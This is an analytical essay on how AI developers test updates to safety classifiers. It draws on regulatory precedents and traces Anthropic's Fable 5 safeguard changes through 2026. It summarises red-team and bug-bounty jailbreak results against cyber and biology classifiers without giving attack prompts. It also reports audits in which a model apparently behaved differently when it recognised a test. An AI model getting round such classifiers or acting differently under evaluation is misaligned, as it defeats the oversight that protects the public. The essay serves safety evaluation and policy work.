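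Anthropic wrote these promises under version 2.2 of its scaling policy. Since February 2026, the policy has relied on risk reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, outside trustees who help choose the company's board, the power to request external reviews of these reports. Such a review could find that Anthropic had tested its updates too little, but only after the company had released them.

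OpenAI's framework covers significant changes in a model's deployment conditions that make the existing safeguards report no longer reasonably applicable. Its examples are enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding significant new features. A much weaker classifier isn't among them but would fit the principle, though OpenAI would decide whether it did.

Google DeepMind's framework links further risk assessment of an existing model to new capabilities or better performance. Under the framework, staff should also revise the safety case after release where necessary. They should therefore revise the safety case if a classifier update contradicts it, but the framework doesn't set a routine check to detect such contradictions.

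### The case for lighter treatment

There are good reasons to treat classifier updates less strictly than new models. Updates don't make the underlying model more capable, developers can reverse them quickly, and requiring a full assessment for each one would discourage improvements.

Users can get more dangerous help from an unchanged model if an update makes its classifier block less, as in the earlier ExploitBench estimate. A rule that applies only to new capabilities would not cover such an update. The damage is limited, however, because a classifier update adds no capability. A developer that has tested its model without classifiers already knows roughly the worst that any update could expose, whereas it doesn't know this about a new model until someone tests it.

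Reversibility is a weaker argument for skipping a new assessment. A developer might need only an hour to restore the old classifier, but it has to discover the problem first. If a bad update goes unnoticed for 30 days, that hour is about 0.1% of the time users are exposed to it. Restoring the old classifier also doesn't take back answers that attackers have already saved. Companies can often return users to the previous model after releasing a new one, too, and few people would accept that as a reason to release models untested. Reversibility does justify lighter checks for problems that people notice immediately, such as a surge in false positives.

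The strongest argument against reassessing every version is that it would delay improvements. If each version needed thousands of hours of expert attacks, developers would save up their changes and leave known holes open in the meantime. A lobbying submission on an earlier draft of the EU Code made a similar objection to assessments every six months, on the grounds that they would divert engineers from safety work.

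However, this argument mainly applies to updates that fix vulnerabilities, because delaying a looser classifier leaves no known vulnerability unfixed. Assessments can also require less work. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lets providers reuse parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate, and it reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant capability benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The two models must also have no known differences, including in safety mitigations, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. A developer could apply the same idea to classifiers by comparing each new version with one that experts have thoroughly tested.

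Regulators and companies in other industries have had to decide which updates need a full assessment. Their solutions are useful, but all of them would need changes to work for safety classifiers.

### Preapproved changes to medical AI

Manufacturers of AI medical devices also want to retrain their software without asking for permission each time. Since December 2022, US law has let them include a predetermined change control plan in an application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without another application.

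In guidance that it finalized in December 2024, the FDA recommends that a plan have three parts:

- A description of the planned modifications, such as retraining on images from a new type of scanner.
- A modification protocol, which covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each update, with pass criteria set in advance.
- An impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each modification and of several together.

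If an update fails its criteria, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. A new intended use generally needs a new application. Routine retraining of a safety classifier could fit into a similar plan, but a new classifier policy would resemble a new intended use and fall outside it.

The comparison with medical devices fails because attackers adapt to each new classifier, whereas last year's patients are usually a reasonable guide to next year's. A plan for classifiers therefore also needs adversarial tests and an expiry date for old results.

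The FDA also reviews each plan before the manufacturer can use it. No regulator does this for safety classifiers, so an AI developer would set its own limits and might be tempted to loosen them when an important update failed to meet them.

### Minor and major changes to certified products

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. Each certificate covers one exact version of a product, so even a small patch produces an uncertified version. The vendor can use a procedure called assurance continuity to avoid starting the evaluation again.

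The vendor writes an impact analysis that lists every change since certification and the evidence each change affects. The certification body then decides whether the changes are minor or major. For minor changes, it extends the certificate's coverage based on the vendor's own analysis and tests. For major changes, an independent laboratory evaluates the product again, reusing earlier results where it can. A change to the security functions the vendor claims for a product is normally major, and several minor changes can together amount to a major one.

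AI developers could adopt much of this. The impact analysis is a formal version of the earlier table showing which evidence remains valid after each change. Having somebody other than the vendor make the final decision reduces the temptation to call every change minor.

Engineers can often trace which functions a change to ordinary software affects, but retraining a classifier adjusts weights throughout it and might alter any of its decisions. Under a careful impact analysis, almost every retraining would therefore count as major, and a new assessment each time would be far too slow for weekly updates. Developers would have to use test results in place of some of the analysis and accept that tests can miss some effects.

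Common Criteria evidence can also become outdated even if the product has not changed. Some certification bodies offer a separate reassessment that tests an unchanged product against newer attacks. Safety classifiers also need this kind of reassessment.

### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to Falcon, a program that runs deep inside Windows and looks for attacks. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed procedures.

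CrowdStrike had two ways of releasing updates. It tested new software code extensively, used it internally and released it in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. Rapid response content, files that specified which suspicious behavior the existing code should look for, went to all customers at once after lighter automated checks. CrowdStrike wanted to send these files quickly because attackers kept changing their methods.

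The file released on July 19 relied on a template with 21 input fields, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value in the last field, so the code had never needed to read it. The new file required a specific value there, so Falcon tried to read data that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. An automated validator should have stopped the file but had a bug. CrowdStrike was also more confident in the file because earlier files of the same type had worked.

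CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, many of the affected computers could no longer start properly to receive a fix, so staff had to repair them by hand. The company later introduced staged releases for this kind of content and gave customers more control over when they receive it.

An AI developer could make the same mistake by treating a change to a threshold or classifier policy as a setting and reviewing it less than code. A one-line threshold change can affect as many users as a new classifier.

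CrowdStrike's failure was obvious, so a staged release would have revealed it on the first group of computers, though staged releases rarely reveal a classifier's misses. The failure is a good argument for putting every update through the same basic release checks, but those checks can't replace tests designed to find misses.

### A change plan for one classifier

Suppose a developer has classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Experts have thoroughly attacked one version, and the safety case relies on the results, so this is the reference version. The plan below combines parts of all three precedents. Its numbers are illustrative, and a real developer would need to derive its own from its risk estimates.

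Before each update, an engineer writes a short impact analysis and proposes one of three routes. Someone outside the classifier team approves the choice. If an update fits more than one route, it takes the strictest.

| Route | Which updates | Illustrative limits |
|---|---|---|
| Regression tests alone | A lower threshold, or a new classifier added beside the old one so that either can block | False positives rise by no more than 25%; reviewers can still read all flagged exchanges; fallback answers pass their usual tests |
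| Adversarial testing | Retraining under the same policy, a higher threshold, or a redesigned stage | Recall and attack limits below; for a higher threshold or a redesign, also 80 expert hours without a universal jailbreak |
| Revised safety case | A narrower policy, a new fallback model, a new main model, or less traffic covered | A new argument and matching tests for every affected claim, approved before release |

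Retraining takes the second route because it can cause negative flips. The developer first runs a non-inferiority test on 5,000 harmful prompts. To pass, the 95% confidence interval for the change in recall must exclude a drop of more than 0.5 percentage points. Suppose the candidate misses 20 prompts that the old classifier caught and catches 25 that it missed. Recall rises by 0.1 points, with an interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so the candidate passes. The plan also allows at most five new misses for any one known jailbreak method, so the same candidate would fail if all 20 newly missed prompts used the same method.

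The candidate has to meet the recall limit against both the previous version and the reference version, so that small losses can't add up over many updates.

Next, an automated attacker makes 400 independent attempts on each version. The new version passes if the 95% interval for the change in the attacker's success rate excludes a rise of five percentage points or more. If the attacker beats the old version about 5% of the time, an equally strong new version will pass roughly nine times in ten. A new version that the attacker beats 7% of the time would still pass about four times in ten, so a developer that couldn't tolerate that increase would need more attempts and a tighter limit.

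The red-teaming evidence expires after 20 updates or 90 days, whichever comes first, and experts then have to attack the current version. The evidence expires immediately if a new attack tool defeats the reference version.

Every update, even a threshold change, goes through the same release steps. The developer runs it in shadow mode, releases it to a small share of accounts, sends planted test requests to every platform and confirms that the old configuration can be restored. If the developer published this plan in its frontier AI framework, California law would probably require the developer to follow it. From 2028, an Illinois auditor could check whether the developer had followed the plan.

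Suppose a bug bounty participant reports on a Monday that a universal jailbreak is circulating online. By that evening, the developer has retrained the classifier and set up the new version to run alongside the old one. False positives rise from 0.10% to 0.12% of benign traffic, a 20% increase, so the developer can deploy the combined system under the first route once it passes the other checks. Over the next two weeks, the developer tests the new version by itself. It meets the recall and attack limits, so the developer retires the old version under the second route.

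A month later, vaccine researchers complain that the classifiers block ordinary questions about growing viruses, and the developer proposes to permit them. The developer had counted those blocks as protection in its safety case, so the update takes the third route. Biosecurity staff have to show that answering the questions adds little risk, and experts try to disguise prohibited requests as ordinary questions about growing viruses. If the experts succeed, the developer keeps the old policy and considers exemptions for individual researchers while it looks for a safer boundary.

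## Claude Fable 5, June to November 2026: how one product's classifier updates were tested

Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards three times in the two months after launch, then adapted them for two new versions of the model. For some of these changes it reported days of testing by outside attackers, and for others it published only one or two percentage figures.

### Attacks on the launch safeguards

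To test Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic wrote offensive cyber tasks that two older models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, could usually complete. If an attacker couldn't get Fable 5 to complete one, the likely reason was the safeguards rather than a lack of ability. Anthropic based most of its own tests on these tasks and gave some to outside companies.

UK AISI attacked the final launch version of the cyber safeguards using methods it chose. Within a few hours, its staff had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but couldn't reliably get it to finish a long one. These findings were interim, and UK AISI was still testing when Fable 5 came out. It warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because the testing window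 was short and its staff had to adapt their methods to long tasks.

A partner that Anthropic doesn't name tried 30 public jailbreaks on the same launch version, and Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful requests. Skilled people, however, could partly defeat the same safeguards within hours.

The biggest number in the launch evidence is the roughly 100,000 attempts that a public bug bounty had received by June 5, which Anthropic believes took around 1,000 hours. Participants were attacking Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. They found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two jailbreaks that each worked on a single, simpler task. A private bounty on Fable 5 itself received only 2,000 attempts, none of them successful.

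If the private attempts took as long on average as the public ones, they total about 20 hours. By the rule of three, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak suggests that such participants would find one at most about once every 330 hours. With 20 hours, the limit is once every seven hours, so the private attempts are weak evidence for the system that users got. In both programs, participants had no API access and couldn't rewind a conversation after a block, so they couldn't use heavily automated attacks.

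Several companies also attacked the safeguards under contract, mostly on the Opus 4.8 variant. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on one task without success. ALICE found some inconsistent blocking of borderline requests but couldn't get the model to complete any task. Trajectory Labs completed a browser exploit with an approach it had developed on an earlier version of the safeguards, and it needed five days to adapt that approach to the launch configuration. This directly measures how long an update delays an attacker who already has a working method, but only for one team and one approach.

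Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of the tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with those models' default safeguards. But an attacker whom Fable 5 blocks can still use Opus 4.8, which is also public. The 5% measures only Fable 5's safeguards, so it doesn't show how much help an attacker could get from Anthropic's models altogether.

The new classifiers made no measurable difference to results on Anthropic's standard harmful prompts. Through the API, Fable 5 gave harmless responses to 96.94% of them with its classifiers on. Mythos 5, the same model without the classifiers, scored 97.09%, a difference within the margin of error. The prompts cover 16 policy areas, but the new classifiers target only a few subjects, so an update to the cyber or biology classifiers would probably leave this result almost unchanged.

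### A hidden safeguard becomes a visible one

Fable 5 also launched with safeguards against helping other companies build frontier AI models, for example by designing the hardware or software that trains them. At first, these safeguards were not visible to users. On June 11, Anthropic changed them to send flagged requests to an Opus model, as the other new classifiers do, and revised the system card to match.

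The card's changelog lists new descriptions of these safeguards but no new tests. The change didn't affect the cyber and biology results, but it did affect one part of Anthropic's argument about misalignment, the risk that the model itself pursues harmful aims. Anthropic says the safeguards make other frontier developers less likely to use Fable 5 for important AI research, where a misaligned model could do particular damage. That claim depends on how reliably the classifiers recognize such research, which would need a separate test.

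### Suspension and a new cyber classifier

On June 12, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The launch version had been publicly available for less than four days.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The same day, Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, calling the jailbreak narrow and arguing that it didn't justify recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The company added that testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

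Those hours are weak evidence against narrow jailbreaks. A system can withstand every attempt at a universal jailbreak and still have many narrow ones, and Anthropic wrote at launch that it expected some. A better defense is that this jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In Anthropic's tests of other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest.

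Anthropic nevertheless trained a new cyber classifier. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier in place.

Anthropic published only one figure for this update: the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic didn't give the number of attempts, so readers can't tell how precise the figure is. The figure covers a single known technique, so it doesn't show whether the classifier now misses attacks that the launch version caught. Anthropic also disclosed that the new version flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging, but not how many more.

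The other evidence comes from researchers at CAISI, which is outside the company. They tested both the old and new safeguards, which is the right comparison to make. However, Anthropic reports only that CAISI found both extraordinarily strong, and doesn't give the methods, the hours spent testing or any difference between the versions. The finding is good evidence against a serious collapse in protection, but it doesn't show which version is stronger.

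Anthropic didn't say in its announcement whether the old classifier kept running beside the new one. If both ran and either could block a request, the launch results would still give a minimum for the system's protection. If the new classifier replaced the old one, the results from UK AISI, the bounties and the automated attacker describe a system that the public used for less than four days. The capability tests on Mythos 5 apply in either case.

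After the redeployment, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). A jailbreak gets points for how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack and how easily they can find it. If it gives them nothing beyond their existing tools, scoring stops at CJS-0.

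The jailbreak in the Amazon finding would probably score at or near zero on Anthropic's own scale, since weaker public models could do the same things. Anthropic still changed its classifier in response, which may have made most of its launch evidence out of date. Its product was suspended, so it probably had little choice.

### The August biology update

Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked. On August 7, Anthropic released a biology classifier with a rewritten policy, after consulting experts inside and outside the company. Fable 5 could now interpret lab results, explain symptoms and help with many clinical tasks. The classifier was still supposed to block professional research in areas such as virology, toxicology and molecular design.

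Anthropic reports that the update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. It also checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. The announcement gives no miss rate and describes no outside attack on the new version.

The 85% figure can't be used as a miss rate, because the remaining fallbacks could include all the harmful requests or none of them. The word "generally" is also imprecise, since a classifier that missed one harmful request in ten would still generally trigger.

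The biology classifiers also had less launch evidence to carry over than the cyber classifier. The June system card has a section on attacks against the cyber safeguards but none on attacks against the new biology classifiers. Its biology chapter covers what the model can do without them. Those capability results still apply after the August update, and they are why a miss rate would be so useful. In one exercise, PhD biologists working with AI specialists and Mythos 5 produced research plans in 16 hours that expert graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

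By August, Opus 5 had also replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology. Anthropic writes that Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable 5 and can't help a malicious user as much, but the August announcement has no figures to support this.

The Anthropic system card for Fable 5.1, published a month later, reported that Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59 on a test of virology knowledge that includes images. On an older version of the same test, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. Expert virologists averaged 0.221. On this one measure, the fallback performs about as well as the model it replaces.

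The fallback can still be useful. Anthropic built the new biology classifiers mainly to restrict help with frontier research, which a test of existing knowledge measures poorly. Its recent frontier models also have an older set of classifiers for harmful requests about chemical and biological weapons. But the safety argument for the fallback now depends on a gap in research ability that probably narrowed when Opus 5 became the fallback, and on whatever safeguards Opus 5 has.

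Anthropic's June commitments to the government also did not require outside testing of the August update, which made the classifier much more permissive. Anthropic had committed to early government testing of models that materially advance the frontier, together with their safeguards, and to sharing new safeguards it built in response to significant jailbreaks so that others could test them. The August update came with no new model and responded to complaints about false positives, not a jailbreak.

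### Fable 5.1: which tests Anthropic repeated

Fable 5.1 came out on September 1 as a new model with revised cyber safeguards. Its classifiers allow all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code but still block the same work on compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more typical of attackers. This table compares the launch tests of Fable 5 with those in the new system card:

| Launch test of Fable 5 | Counterpart for Fable 5.1 |
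|---|---|
| UK AISI's attack on the cyber safeguards | None reported |
| Public and private bug bounties | None reported |
| Automated attacker | Run on both models with revised tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts |
| ALICE | None reported |
| 30 public jailbreaks | None reported, but Gray Swan ran its own automated attacker |
| Standard harmful prompts with classifiers on | Repeated with classifiers off |

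The automated attack is the best comparison in the card. Anthropic had removed two tasks, added seven and upgraded the grader, so the new scores aren't comparable with the 5% from June. It reran the attack on Fable 5 and also ran it on Fable 5.1, eight times each, and found the two about equally robust. Developers should do this whenever they change a test. But Anthropic doesn't say in the card which version of Fable 5's classifiers was used, so we can't tell from the result whether the July update had made that model more or less robust.

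Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. With 74 hours of testing, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one universal jailbreak every 25 hours. This result is compatible with Anthropic's expectation at Fable 5's launch that the safeguards would hold up for several days against top experts, but 74 hours of testing can't confirm that expectation.

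The testers reported 11 possible successes, and Anthropic's judgment of them depends on the classifier policy. Anthropic dismissed one because the policy now permits finding and fixing a vulnerability. The other ten relied on requests that the policy permits individually. Six of the ten produced no working exploit, and in the other four the testers got one only with help from a second, less capable model. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do about as well without Fable 5. It could have tested this by having the second model attempt the same four tasks on its own.

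10a Labs got nothing from Fable 5.1 that an attacker could use. Gray Swan's automated attacker produced no working exploits in 24 scenarios. In separate conversations, it got useful information on two of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones.

The July figure of over 99% measured how often the classifier blocked a method of getting Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities. Under the new policy, Fable 5.1 is supposed to help with much of that work when the source code is available, so the July figure can't serve as evidence about Fable 5.1.

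Anthropic also tested for false positives. It sampled cyber-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to pick out purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less of this work than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5 did. To test vulnerability finding, Anthropic sampled traffic flagged by its monitoring probes and divided it into source code and compiled programs. Fable 5.1 blocked less of the source-code work than Fable 5 did. However, because the sample included only flagged traffic, it excluded the kinds of harmful requests that the probes miss.

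The overall safety claim became weaker between June and September. In June, Anthropic reported that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. In September, it reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. Its example of a critical jailbreak is one that is universal, easy to discover and easy to turn into an attack. A universal jailbreak that experts took weeks to find and kept secret might not qualify. Trajectory Labs' result supports the stronger claim for Fable 5.1, but only for its 74 hours of testing.

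The lack of UK AISI findings is the largest gap, because UK AISI had made the most progress against the launch safeguards. eWeek reported that Anthropic didn't give UK AISI the Mythos version before release. Fable 5.1 has the same weights as that version but its own classifiers, and the system card includes no UK AISI findings about those classifiers.

### Results that changed without an update

Results from repeated tests on the standard harmful prompts are easy to misread. In June, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 gave harmless responses to 98.51% of these prompts on claude.ai. In its September card, Anthropic reported 99.54% for the same model and attributed differences of this kind to routine updates to the evaluation. Fable 5.1 scored 99.53%. Comparing that score with the June figure would suggest that the new model gives about a third as many harmful responses as Fable 5, but the two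 models' September scores are nearly identical.

The name "Fable" also refers to different setups in the two cards. The June results for Fable 5 include the effect of its classifiers. In September, Anthropic ran this part of the evaluation without classifiers, and "Fable 5.1" on claude.ai means the model with its system prompt. Through the API, with no system prompt, Fable 5.1 scored 94.67%, compared with 96.94% for Fable 5. Since the classifiers had made no measurable difference in June, most of that drop probably comes from the model. Anthropic attributes the lower score mainly to questions about illegal drugs and says its grading is deliberately strict.

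Biology is more of a concern because, in long conversations about biological weapons, the new model behaved appropriately less often than Mythos 5 when neither had a system prompt. Anthropic writes that the system prompt and its production safeguards help close the gap. Safety therefore depends more on the classifiers, since the new model is more likely than Mythos 5 to answer a harmful request that they miss.

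According to the September card, Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards that Anthropic deployed with Fable 5. These could include either the strict June classifier or the more permissive August one. Even if the classifier is identical, earlier whole-system results don't apply to Fable 5.1, because the new model itself refuses less.

### Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable 5.2 as having strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organizations can apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2 through verification programs that Anthropic had recently expanded. The expansion matters even if no classifier changes, because tests of Fable's safeguards don't cover people who use Mythos instead.

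In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the new system card, including its chapters on cyber and safeguards. Evidence about the new model's safeguards has to come from that card, because the September attack results don't automatically apply to an upgraded model. The most informative result on whether protection has changed would be the automated attacker's scores on Fable 5.1 and 5.2 with identical tasks.

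Tests of the whole system may also become harder to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the new card's finding that in 43% of Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity suggested that it had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced something it did. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behavior.

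Those audits test for misaligned behavior, not misuse. But either the model or its classifiers can stop a user's request. If the model refuses more often when it recognizes a test, testing the whole system will overstate the protection in ordinary use. Testing the classifiers separately on stored exchanges avoids this problem.

### Published tests for each update

The last column covers the evidence that Anthropic published when it launched Fable 5:

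| Date | Change | Published evidence | Launch evidence afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 11 | Safeguard against frontier AI development becomes a visible fallback | Revised description; no new test in the changelog | Cyber and biology results stand |
| July 1 | New cyber classifier | Over 99% of one technique blocked; CAISI's judgment of both versions | Attack results stand only if the old classifier kept running |
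| August 7 | New biology policy and retrained classifier | About 85% fewer fallbacks; an internal check, with no miss rate | Capability results stand; results with the classifier on don't carry over |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1, with a narrower cyber policy | Automated attacks, two contracted teams, and tests of coverage and false positives | New results replace some of it; no new UK AISI or bounty results |
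| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | System card with chapters on cyber and safeguards | Attack results need repeating on the new model |

Anthropic published much more about the safeguards when it released a new model than when it changed only a classifier. The September card has several pages of attack results, while the July and August announcements each contain one percentage on the new classifier's performance. The August update needed outside testing more than the July one, because it deliberately let the model answer many more requests in a dangerous field. But the only outside test Anthropic reported for either update was CAISI's test of the stricter July classifier, which had the government's attention.

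Anthropic may well have tested more than it published. It has an automated attacker that it can run on any version of the classifiers, and it told users in July that the classifiers might change in response to feedback. Publishing the attacker's scores against the old and new versions with every update would take little effort and would let outsiders see whether protection had weakened. If the company left out the tasks and successful prompts, the scores would help attackers very little.

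### Other developers

Fable 5 is an unusual case. Anthropic announced its updates with dates and reasons, and also disclosed embarrassing facts, such as that contractors' conversations bypassed its biology classifiers for eleven months. Outsiders can't tell whether a company that publishes less tests its updates better or worse.

OpenAI's closest equivalent is its 2025 account of repeated testing by UK AISI. The exchange it describes was longer than any Anthropic has described for a single update to Fable 5, but OpenAI doesn't give results for each version. The jailbreak results in its GPT-6 Astra system card come from the main model without its production safeguards, so they can't show whether a classifier update made the product safer.

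In its announcements, Anthropic identifies Fable 5's classifiers only by release date, so an outside tester working in July or August would have had to infer the version from the date. OpenAI gives the model behind its moderation endpoint a dated name, which a customer can record with a test result.

Google DeepMind has promised to revise safety cases where necessary, but outsiders can't tell from that promise what the company did after any particular classifier update. To judge that, they would need a dated description of the change and results for the versions before and after it. Google's ShieldGemma is easier to check because other developers can run it.

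Some of the most detailed results come from outside the large AI companies. Sangfor's round-by-round scores for its guardrail are more systematic than anything in Anthropic's announcements about Fable 5. However, Anthropic has published far more about what happens when people adapt their attacks.

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, and examines how transparent and verifiable they are. A similar comparison for classifier updates would have to include blog posts, changelogs and help pages, because much of what Anthropic disclosed about Fable 5's classifiers between June and September appeared there rather than in a new system card.
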